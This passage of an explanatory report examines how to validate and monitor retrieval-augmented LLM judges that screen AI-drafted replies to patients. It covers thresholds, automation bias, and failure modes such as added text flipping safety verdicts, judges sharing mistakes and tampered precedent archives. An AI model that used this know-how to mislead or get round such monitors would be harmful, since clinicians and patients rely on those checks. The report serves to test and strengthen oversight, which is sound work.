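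By default, the margin is a tenth of the physicians' disagreement, which is one minus their alpha. If their alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels' alpha is allowed to fall as low as 0.56. The margin shrinks as the physicians agree more closely, which makes the test stricter for the judge.

Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where they knew the correct labels. With 100 cases, it passed 88% of the simulated judges that were more accurate than the human raters, and with 200 cases it passed 98%. It passed fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. The test needed more cases when the labels were yes-or-no. On real data, they tried 18 models on 20 collections of human labels. The models passed in 35.3% of the combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. One collection, of small photographs, also had established correct labels.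 On that collection, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

A pass means little if the physicians hardly agree. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the physicians. If the physicians all overlook missing swelling warnings, a judge that overlooks them too will match their answers. Human reviewers can miss a lot: the first reviewers in Cecil and Freedman's study overlooked most factual errors.

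Pooled results may not show that one group of raters applies a different standard. On a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. A clinic could run the check separately for nurses and physicians if each group supplies at least three labels per draft.

#### What the tests say about past cases

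Neither test shows whether precedents help. A judge can pass with precedents and fail without them even if the two versions' results differ by only one or two drafts, one just above the threshold and the other just below. To find out whether precedents made a difference, a builder has to test the difference directly, as McNemar's test does.

Both papers did try adding rated examples to the prompt, though, with mixed results. Calderon and colleagues tested four models on five collections, giving them four random examples with the majority's labels. The judge's average share against the raters rose in 13 of the 20 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 2. The largest gains were on summaries, where GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 53% to 79%. The researchers think the examples taught the models to spread their scores as the experts did, which would shift the threshold without requiring the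 models to understand the summaries any better. On replies to queer teenagers seeking support, GPT-4o's share fell from 82% to 75%.

Omar and colleagues tested newer models and found no overall benefit. Judges passed in 35.3% of combinations with examples and in 37.3% without. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 80% of the collections with examples and 65% without, but GPT-5.6 Luna passed on only 29% with examples and 41% without. Neither paper reports choosing the examples by similarity to the case, so these results are evidence about examples in general and not about retrieval. They do show that a builder can't assume examples will help one model because they helped another.

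### What a report of such a comparison should contain

A reader could check most claims about retrieved cases if researchers published the following:

- **Counts of messages for each judge.** These are the faulty messages flagged, faulty messages missed, sound messages flagged and sound messages passed. With them, nobody would have to reconstruct RAEC's missed messages from its concordance figures.
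- **The messages gained and lost** when the judge sees past cases, with an interval for the difference. Percentages for the two judges separately aren't enough.
- **The score of a judge that never flags**, on every measure that gives credit for sound drafts.
- **Counts for each error code**, including how many codes were possible.
- **How many matches were empty lists** and how many were correctly identified errors.
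- **How the researchers drew the sample**, which judge's flags they used, and the weight of each group, with results both before and after weighting.
- **Who labelled the drafts**, what instructions they had, and how well they agreed with one another. If there was only one rater, the report should say so next to the main result.
- **The main measure and the margin**, if there is one, with the reasons for choosing them and a statement of whether the researchers chose them before seeing the results.
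- **The labels themselves**, where privacy allows, or at least a table with one row per message showing what the physician and each judge reported, without the text of the message.

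## Setting the threshold and sending cases to people

Agreement with physicians measures how good a judge is, but a guardrail also has to act on each draft. It can flag the draft to a clinician as probably containing a particular error, pass it with little or no review, or abstain, giving no verdict and asking a clinician to read it. Flags and abstentions take about the same amount of a clinician's time, but only a flag identifies the likely error.

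The builder needs an estimate of how likely each draft is to contain an error, and a threshold above which a person checks the draft. RAEC, the judge that Chen and colleagues built, gives confidence scores only with the error codes it assigns, so it gives no such estimate for drafts in which it finds no errors.

### What a missed error costs

Suppose a review costs 1 unit of a clinician's time, and an error that reaches a patient costs 50 units on average. If a draft has probability *p* of containing an error, passing it costs 50 × *p* on average. Reviewing it costs 1, assuming for now that the clinician catches every error. Review is therefore cheaper when

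*p* > cost of a review / cost of a missed error = 1 / 50 = 2%

So a clinician should read even a draft that is 95% likely to be sound. A judge that flags only drafts more likely to be faulty than sound has a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if missing an error is just twice as bad as reviewing a draft.

The next table compares two invented judges on 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain an error.

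| | Judge A | Judge B | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 90 | 290 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 75 | 95 | 100 |
| Errors missed | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Precision | 83% | 33% | 10% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Total cost | 1,340 | 540 | 1,000 |

Judge A has a much better F1, but it costs more than twice as much as Judge B and more than reviewing everything without a judge. F1 equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), so it gives a false alarm the same weight as a miss. RAEC could have the same problem. Its F1 for error codes nearly doubled with precedents, but the number of faulty messages it passed may hardly have changed.

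Nobody knows exactly how many reviews are worth doing to prevent one missed error, but the clinic only needs a rough estimate. In this example, Judge A is the best choice if the number is below 10, and Judge B is best if it is between 10 and 142. Above 142, the best option is for clinicians to read everything.

The threshold should also depend on how much harm the error could do. A missing warning about swelling can be dangerous, while a slightly cold tone usually isn't, so the clinic could set a low threshold for the first and a high one for the second. These thresholds work only if the judge's probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, the builder can try several thresholds on labelled drafts and keep the one that results in the least total harm from missed errors and unnecessary reviews.

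### How much a clean sample proves

A clinic needs to know how many of the passed drafts contain errors before it stops reading them. Suppose a physician reads a random sample of 29 passed drafts and finds no errors. If 10% of passed drafts contained errors, the probability of drawing 29 without any would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Because this is below 5%, the clinic can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. With 28 drafts the probability would be 5.2%, which is too high.

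A claim of less than 5% needs 59 clean drafts, and any errors in the sample raise the number:

| Errors found in the sample | Drafts needed to claim below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These are weak guarantees for the work involved. A clinic that passes 1,000 drafts a week could read 59 of them, find no errors, and still send almost 50 faulty replies a week. The builder also has to choose the sample size in advance. If the physician finds an error in the 59th draft and keeps reading until the total reaches 93, the real confidence is lower than 95%.

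The calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only a third of them, 59 drafts with no noticed errors show only that the true error rate is below 15%, because the 5% limit applies to the errors the physician notices.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use the same kind of calculation to choose a judge's thresholds. Their judge decides whether a model's answer to a factual question is true or false. The builder sets a target, such as at most 20% wrong verdicts, and the method looks for thresholds that meet it with 95% confidence. It works like this:

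1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. The program uses the probabilities that the judge gave to the words "True" and "False" to measure how uncertain it was.
2. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the program accepts the verdict.
3. Otherwise, the program searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
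4. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains. Badshah and colleagues intend these cases for human review, but in their experiments they simply left them out.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

uncertainty = −*p* × log(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of "True". With natural logarithms, uncertainty peaks at 0.69 when *p* is 50% and falls to 0.20 when *p* is 95% or 5%.

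To set the thresholds, the program runs both versions of the judge on labelled answers and tries every pair of thresholds. For each pair, it counts the accepted verdicts and how many of them are wrong, then uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. It keeps the pair that accepts the most verdicts among those whose upper limit is within the target. The sample sizes in the table above come from the same method.

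Badshah and colleagues tested this on 2,000 questions from each of four public datasets, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them, and repeated the split 100 times. The results below are for a target of 20%, with the small open model Qwen3-8B both writing and judging the answers. Coverage is the share of cases in which the program accepted a verdict.

| Dataset | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Error rate with search | Coverage with search, corrected |
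|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

The average error rate stayed within the target for all 32 combinations of dataset, judge and answering model, which is good evidence that the method works on average. But the guarantee applies to each choice of thresholds, and Badshah and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 splits exceeded the target.

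The last column matters because the proof covers only thresholds fixed in advance. A program that tries up to a million pairs of thresholds will find some that look safe by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore report a corrected version, which divides the allowed 5% risk of a false guarantee by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, showing that the error rate is below 5% would take 328 clean cases instead of 59. They consider this correction far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. A clinic could avoid the correction by choosing thresholds on one set of labelled drafts and checking them on another.

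A target of 20% is too lax for a medical guardrail. With a 5% target, the uncorrected method accepted 12% of this judge's verdicts on TriviaQA and almost none on the other datasets. The corrected method accepted almost none on any dataset. Stronger judges would presumably do better, since the judges tested had only 4 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model tested had 70 billion, but it was used only to write answers.

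#### Did the search results help?

The judge was clearly more accurate with search results. On HotpotQA, for example, its accuracy rose from 58% to 76% before any thresholds were applied. But its coverage also rose without search results. In one control, the judge got the second prompt with the space for results left empty, and its coverage on HotpotQA rose from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% with real results. Badshah and colleagues write that the controls without retrieval reached at most 7%, which overlooks this one. Much of the gain in coverage may therefore come from the wording of the second prompt, which tells the judge to use its "best judgment" if the results are inconclusive.

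#### What would have to change for a clinic

The method retrieves web pages, not past cases. A clinic could use the same design to retrieve past cases from an archive, showing them to the judge only when it is uncertain, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

The target also combines wrong passes and wrong flags, so a judge that never flags anything can meet it when errors are rare. A guardrail needs a separate limit on the error rate among passed drafts, set well below the error rate among all drafts.

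The reference labels in the experiment came from another language model, which compared each answer with a known correct one. This is easier than judging a reply to a patient, but the labeling method still affected coverage. On Natural Questions, with a 14-billion-parameter judge and a target of 15%, coverage was 56% with the model's labels and zero when an answer had to match the correct one word for word. A clinic would need physicians' labels, and new ones whenever it changed the judge or the model that writes the drafts.

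### Unfamiliar cases and mixed verdicts

Retrieved cases could provide another reason to abstain. If a patient asks about a rare drug and the nearest past message has a cosine similarity of only 0.4, the archive contains little relevant material, and a clinician should perhaps read the draft. The same applies if the five nearest rated examples are split three to two between faulty and sound. The replies in precedents can also conflict, for instance when two of the five tell patients to stop the drug and three tell them to continue.

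Wu and colleagues propose both signals, distance and mixed labels, as reasons to send a case to a person, but their results don't show that either finds a judge's mistakes. The judge was right in 92% of the 50 cases that their neighbourhood-difficulty score marked as ambiguous, about the same rate as in their main experiment. The test also has the limitation that every case in the dataset has the same label.

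Distance measures how unusual a question is, not whether the draft is wrong. A draft may answer a rare question well, and a draft about lisinopril may omit the swelling warning even though the archive holds hundreds of similar messages. Distance is therefore a better reason to abstain than to flag, and it can't replace the judge's own estimate.

A builder can test these signals without running any new models, by sorting the labelled drafts by similarity to their nearest past case and comparing the judge's error rates in the most and least familiar quarters. If the rates are about the same, distance doesn't help predict the judge's errors. The method of Badshah and colleagues works with any measure of uncertainty, because a poor measure lowers coverage without weakening the guarantee. A builder could run it once with entropy and once with the neighbours' disagreement, and keep whichever lets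 the judge decide more cases.

### The person as the last check

All of this assumes that a person who reads a draft will find the error. Biro and colleagues tested that assumption in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies and could edit them before sending. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

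- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a child's stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without edits. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

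Two-thirds is a rough estimate because it comes from only four errors and 20 physicians, and physicians may take more care with real patients or less care on a busy day. But a catch rate near one-third would change the cost example a lot. At one-third, Judge A's total cost would rise from 1,340 to 3,840, and Judge B's from 540 to about 3,710. Having clinicians read everything would cost about 4,330, more than using either judge. The threshold for review would rise from 2% to 6%, because each review would prevent only a third as much harm.

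A flag that names the error should improve the catch rate, since the clinician only has to confirm it. An abstention doesn't name an error, so the guardrail should at least give its reason for abstaining, such as "no similar past messages about this drug".

#### What an absent flag does

Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. A guardrail could make this worse. Clinicians who have seen it catch errors may assume an unflagged draft is safe and read it less carefully than they would have without a guardrail. Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias.

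Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in another medical task in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs in simulated cases, each with one dangerous prescription. Students missed the danger in 49.1% of cases without an alert system and in 8.3% when an alert correctly warned them. When the system was running but didn't flag the dangerous drug, they missed it in 77.8%, even though the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

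By these figures, an alert system that caught 60% of dangerous prescriptions would leave students missing about 36% of them (0.6 × 8.3% + 0.4 × 77.8%). If students had stayed as careful as they were without alerts, they would have missed 25%. With a system that caught fewer than about 41%, students would miss more dangerous prescriptions than they would with no alerts. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because whenever the system missed the dangerous drug it also gave a false warning about a safe one, which could have distracted the students.

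Wrong AI results can also mislead experienced doctors. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists chest X-rays with results that supposedly came from an AI system. For four patients with lung cancer, the result was deliberately wrong and read "Normal". Without AI results, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan 2.7% of the time. With the false result, this rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented it. The analysis included only five radiologists, so the exact figures are uncertain.

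A label that reads "Normal" is more explicit than a missing flag. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier mammography study that more closely resembles a guardrail that raises no flag. When software failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it recognised the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for a separate group who worked without it.

The effect could be larger for AI-drafted replies, because fluent, confident writing may make a draft seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers this plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

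A clinic could use its own inbox simulation to measure how much the guardrail reduces clinicians' vigilance. It would plant known errors in drafts that the guardrail passes, then randomly assign clinicians to review them with the guardrail on or off. The clinic would compare the share of errors each group catches, and could use the share caught with the guardrail on to set its threshold.

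## How the guardrail fails in use

A judge can agree well with physicians on a test sample and still fail later, because the archive, the clinic's rules and the drafting model all change. Retrieval also lets a judge fail in ways that a baseline judge can't. Researchers have measured two of these problems in other LLM judges: irrelevant text can change a verdict, and different judges often make the same mistakes. The other problems are mostly inferred from how retrieval works.

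### Added text that changes the verdict

Precedents are supposed to change some verdicts, but any added text may change others for no good reason. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured this with five models that label content as safe or unsafe: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text along with a request.) The models judged 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages added. They also judged chatbots' replies to these requests, with and without the passages. The passages were harmless and the requests and replies stayed the same, so the verdicts should have stayed the same too. The researchers counted how often they didn't:

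flip rate = cases whose verdict changed / all cases

On average, the models flipped their verdicts on 10.9% of requests and 8.4% of replies. The worst model did so on 24% of requests.

Most flips made a correct verdict wrong: 72% for requests, and 64% in a sample of 150 replies that the researchers labelled by hand. Those shares are less alarming than they sound, because a guardrail that is usually right has mostly correct verdicts to flip. If it were right 90% of the time and flipped at random, 90% of its flips would be for the worse. It is more worrying that the passages seem to have pushed the guardrails toward "safe" whatever the request, since only 33% of flips on harmless requests were for the worse. Five calm, competent replies from clinicians might likewise make a judge more likely to pass a bad draft.

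One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. When the models judged replies, random passages caused slightly fewer flips than relevant ones, with one exception, but still caused many. Telling the models to ignore the passages reduced flips on replies, but on requests it increased the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the five models. More reasoning lowered the flip rate of gpt-oss-120B by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports similar instability when judges of text also see an irrelevant image.

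Other judges seem harder to distract. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges short explanations of slang and recent events mentioned in the requests they were judging. On 194 such requests, the right explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, and explanations for other requests caused no notable drop. The explanations were much shorter than five Wikipedia passages, which may be why they did less harm. F1 can also stay level while individual verdicts flip in both directions.

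Precedents differ from both kinds of text because each one contains a complete answer that the judge can compare with the draft. The closest evidence comes from a test on news summaries. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that judges were more precise when they could see the original article, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. An article has many acceptable summaries, and the reference led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. Replies to patients are more like summaries, so a draft could attract flags simply for differing from the precedents. (The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar they had set in advance, so the size of the effect needs confirming.)

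Without labels, a clinic can measure its flip rate, which is how often precedents change the judge's verdict, by running the judge with and without them on the same drafts. RAEC's flip rate can't be calculated from its published counts, which show 43 fewer flagged messages with precedents, because hundreds of verdicts could have changed in both directions. Running the baseline judge twice shows how many verdicts change by chance, and a run with random precedents shows how many change because of irrelevant context. Clinicians can then review a sample of the drafts whose verdicts changed and decide which verdict was right.

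### Judges that share mistakes

An obvious safeguard is to ask several judges and trust them when they agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much this adds. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They did this for 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had labelled. If *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

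effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Some of the pairs were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may only mean siding with a large minority of people. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

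Newer models don't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07), but a mixed panel of eleven models was slightly less accurate than the three strong models alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

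Judges that read the same retrieved text have another reason to make the same mistake. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *JABER*, a method for deciding when a label needs another check. The first label for a claim about the publication date of *The Hobbit* was correct. The researchers then gave two models a background note with the date wrong by one day, and both supported the wrong label. A third model, which searched for evidence without seeing the note, restored the correct label. The researchers planted the error and tested only 40 claims, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

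They also looked at repeated judgments on LLMBar, a collection of paired answers with human preferences. On its adversarial part, later judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong. Agreement from a later judgment therefore barely raised the odds that the first choice was right, multiplying them by 1.004 (68.8 / 68.5).

In a clinic, three judges could read the same five past replies, none of which includes a swelling warning, and all pass a draft that lacks one. At least one judge should therefore work without the precedents. Clinicians should also label a random sample of the drafts on which every judge agreed, since Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted labels for finding shared mistakes.

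### When past practice is wrong

Precedents lead the judge to treat common practice as the standard, whether or not it is good. Suppose only 40% of past replies about new blood-pressure tablets warn of swelling. If the search picks five of these replies roughly at random, at least three will lack the warning in 68% of searches, and the judge may conclude that a draft doesn't need one. If 80% of past replies include the warning, the figure falls to 6%.

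Chen and colleagues didn't test for this, but their results suggest how it could happen. With precedents, RAEC became more tolerant of instructions it had called ambiguous, which was probably an improvement. The same tolerance would do harm if the clinicians shared a habit of leaving out a warning.

Ordinary validation might not reveal the problem, because the reviewing physician may have the same habit. If the baseline judge flags a missing warning, the judge with precedents passes the draft, and none of the retrieved replies contains the warning, the precedents probably caused the flip. A pharmacist or a clinician from another department could check these drafts against published guidance without seeing the precedents.

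A clinic can also examine the archive by listing perhaps ten instructions that must never be missing and counting how often past replies include them. Those that are often missing belong in the judge's prompt as explicit rules. Adding these rules might also reduce false alarms. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge different kinds of information and found that stating the requirements cut false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer.

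### AI drafts that return as precedents

Clinicians used only 8.4% of the AI drafts in the test set, so most of the archived replies probably didn't begin as drafts, although Chen and colleagues call them "clinician-edited". If 8.4% of the whole archive began as drafts, about 36% of searches that return five precedents would include at least one such reply. If clinicians used 20% of drafts, as in Stanford's 2023 pilot, 67% of searches would. The real figures probably vary a lot by physician, because RAEC searches each physician's own messages.

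A feedback loop could weaken the guardrail over time. If the drafting model leaves out a warning and a busy clinician sends the draft anyway, the reply enters the archive as an example of what clinicians do. The next draft with the same omission then looks normal to the judge. The judge would gradually flag fewer drafts, and the clinic might think the drafts were getting better.

To prevent this, a builder can store each draft with the reply the clinician sent and measure how much of the draft's wording remains. Replies that keep most of a draft should stay out of the archive until a clinician has rated them. The builder can also track the average similarity between new drafts and the replies retrieved for them. A steady rise would be a sign that the archived replies are becoming more like the model's own drafts.

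The guardrail could send its reports straight back to the drafting model for revision. Kumar and colleagues tried this on a task in which answers had to meet written requirements. The first answers met 84% of the requirements. After revisions based on reports from a judge that wasn't shown the task, they met only 70%, whereas telling the model to revise without a report raised the figure to 87%. RAEC's judge is given the patient's message and parts of the record, so its advice should be better than that judge's. But its advice could still make drafts worse where the clinic has unwritten rules that the judge hasn't been given.

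### Outdated cases and old validation

Suppose a clinic starts sending refill requests to a pharmacist instead of the physician. The judge may flag a draft that follows the new rule, because it differs from all five precedents, but will pass a draft that follows the old rule, because it matches them. Clinicians would probably notice the false flags, because they would keep dismissing them, but no flag would alert them to the drafts that wrongly passed.

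Adding the new rule to the instructions may not be enough. Alloula and colleagues found that safety judges rarely changed their verdicts when a new definition of "unsafe" conflicted with what they had learned in training. Training is unlikely to have as strong an effect on how a model judges refill requests, but the precedents would bias it toward the old rule. When a rule changes, the clinic should remove the affected replies from the archive the same day. It can then write a few drafts that follow the old rule and a few that follow the new one, and check that the judge tells them apart.

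A new drafting model may make different errors from the old one, so the judge's sensitivity on the old model's drafts is a poor guide to how many of the new errors it will catch. Clinicians therefore need to label a new sample whenever the clinic or a provider changes the drafting model, the judge or the embedding model.

### Errors too rare for the archive

Retrieval helps least when the archive contains nothing similar. If one message in 1,000 describes signs of a blood clot, a physician's own archive of 50 exchanges has a 95% chance of containing none. The search will still return something, perhaps five replies about sore muscles, and these could make a message about a clot look routine. Searching more widely would help, because an archive the size of RAEC's (146,681 exchanges) would hold about 147 such messages.

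Rated examples are scarcer. If a clinic has 300 of them, an error that occurs in one draft in 200 has a 22% chance of appearing in none. It has a 61% chance of being absent from a validation sample of 100 drafts, so the clinic might never learn how well the judge detects it.

Similarity scores won't reveal a rare error in a draft on a common topic. To test for such errors, a clinician can plant them in correct drafts, as MEDEC did with clinical notes, and see whether each version of the judge catches them. Some rare errors can be handled without an LLM. An ordinary program can compare the name in a greeting with the patient's record and send every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse.

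### Other patients' records in the prompt

When RAEC uses precedents, its judge receives private messages from up to five other exchanges, usually with other patients. Chen and colleagues describe the message pairs as de-identified and say they removed unneeded metadata to reduce the privacy risk, but the data they kept include the message's sender and the recipient's name. Even without names, a rare illness and a date can identify someone.

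Details from a precedent could also turn up in the judge's explanation. The judge might write that the current patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, when the patient in the precedent did, and a clinician might act on the mistake. She and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieval systems leaked the contents of their databases, although that work did not concern judges. A program can catch many such leaks by searching each explanation for names, dates and drugs that appear in the precedents but not in the current patient's record. The clinic should make sure its agreement with the model's provider covers the precedents as well as the current message. It should also restrict who can edit the archive, because anyone who can add or alter cases could deliberately change the judge's verdicts.

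### A monitoring routine

Complaints from clinicians won't reveal most of these failures, because clinicians overlook many errors and have little reason to return to a draft that passed. A clinic needs regular checks:

1. **Log every verdict** with the precedents behind it, their similarity scores, and the versions of the judge, the instructions and the drafting model. Storing each precedent's identifier instead of its text avoids making another copy of patients' messages.
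2. **Run the baseline judge as well** on a random tenth of the drafts. Record the flip rate for each error code, separating flags that the precedents added from flags that they removed.
3. **Audit drafts every month.** Someone other than the clinician who sent the reply should label a random sample of unflagged drafts, mixed with drafts on which the two versions disagreed. The auditor shouldn't see the verdicts or the precedents.
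4. **Keep a fixed set of drafts with planted errors**, including rare ones, along with some sound drafts. Run both versions on this set every month and after every change, and keep it out of the archive.
5. **Inspect the archive every few months** for old cases, replies that began as AI drafts, and missing safety instructions.

The clinic should also decide in advance when to switch retrieval off:

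| What the clinic finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Auditors side with the baseline judge on at least 15 of 20 disagreements | Switch retrieval off |
| The judge with precedents misses a serious planted error that the baseline catches | Switch retrieval off for that type of message |
| A rule has changed, but old replies are still in the archive | Switch retrieval off for that topic until someone removes them |
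| Another patient's details appear in an explanation | Switch retrieval off everywhere at once |
| The error rate among unflagged drafts exceeds the clinic's limit | Have clinicians review every draft, and check whether the baseline does better |

If the two versions were equally good, the baseline would win at least 15 of 20 disagreements only about 2% of the time. With monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 22%. That is acceptable because a false alarm does little harm, since the guardrail keeps running as the baseline judge while the clinic investigates. The clinic should switch retrieval back on only when the corrected version beats the baseline on drafts that weren't used to make the correction.
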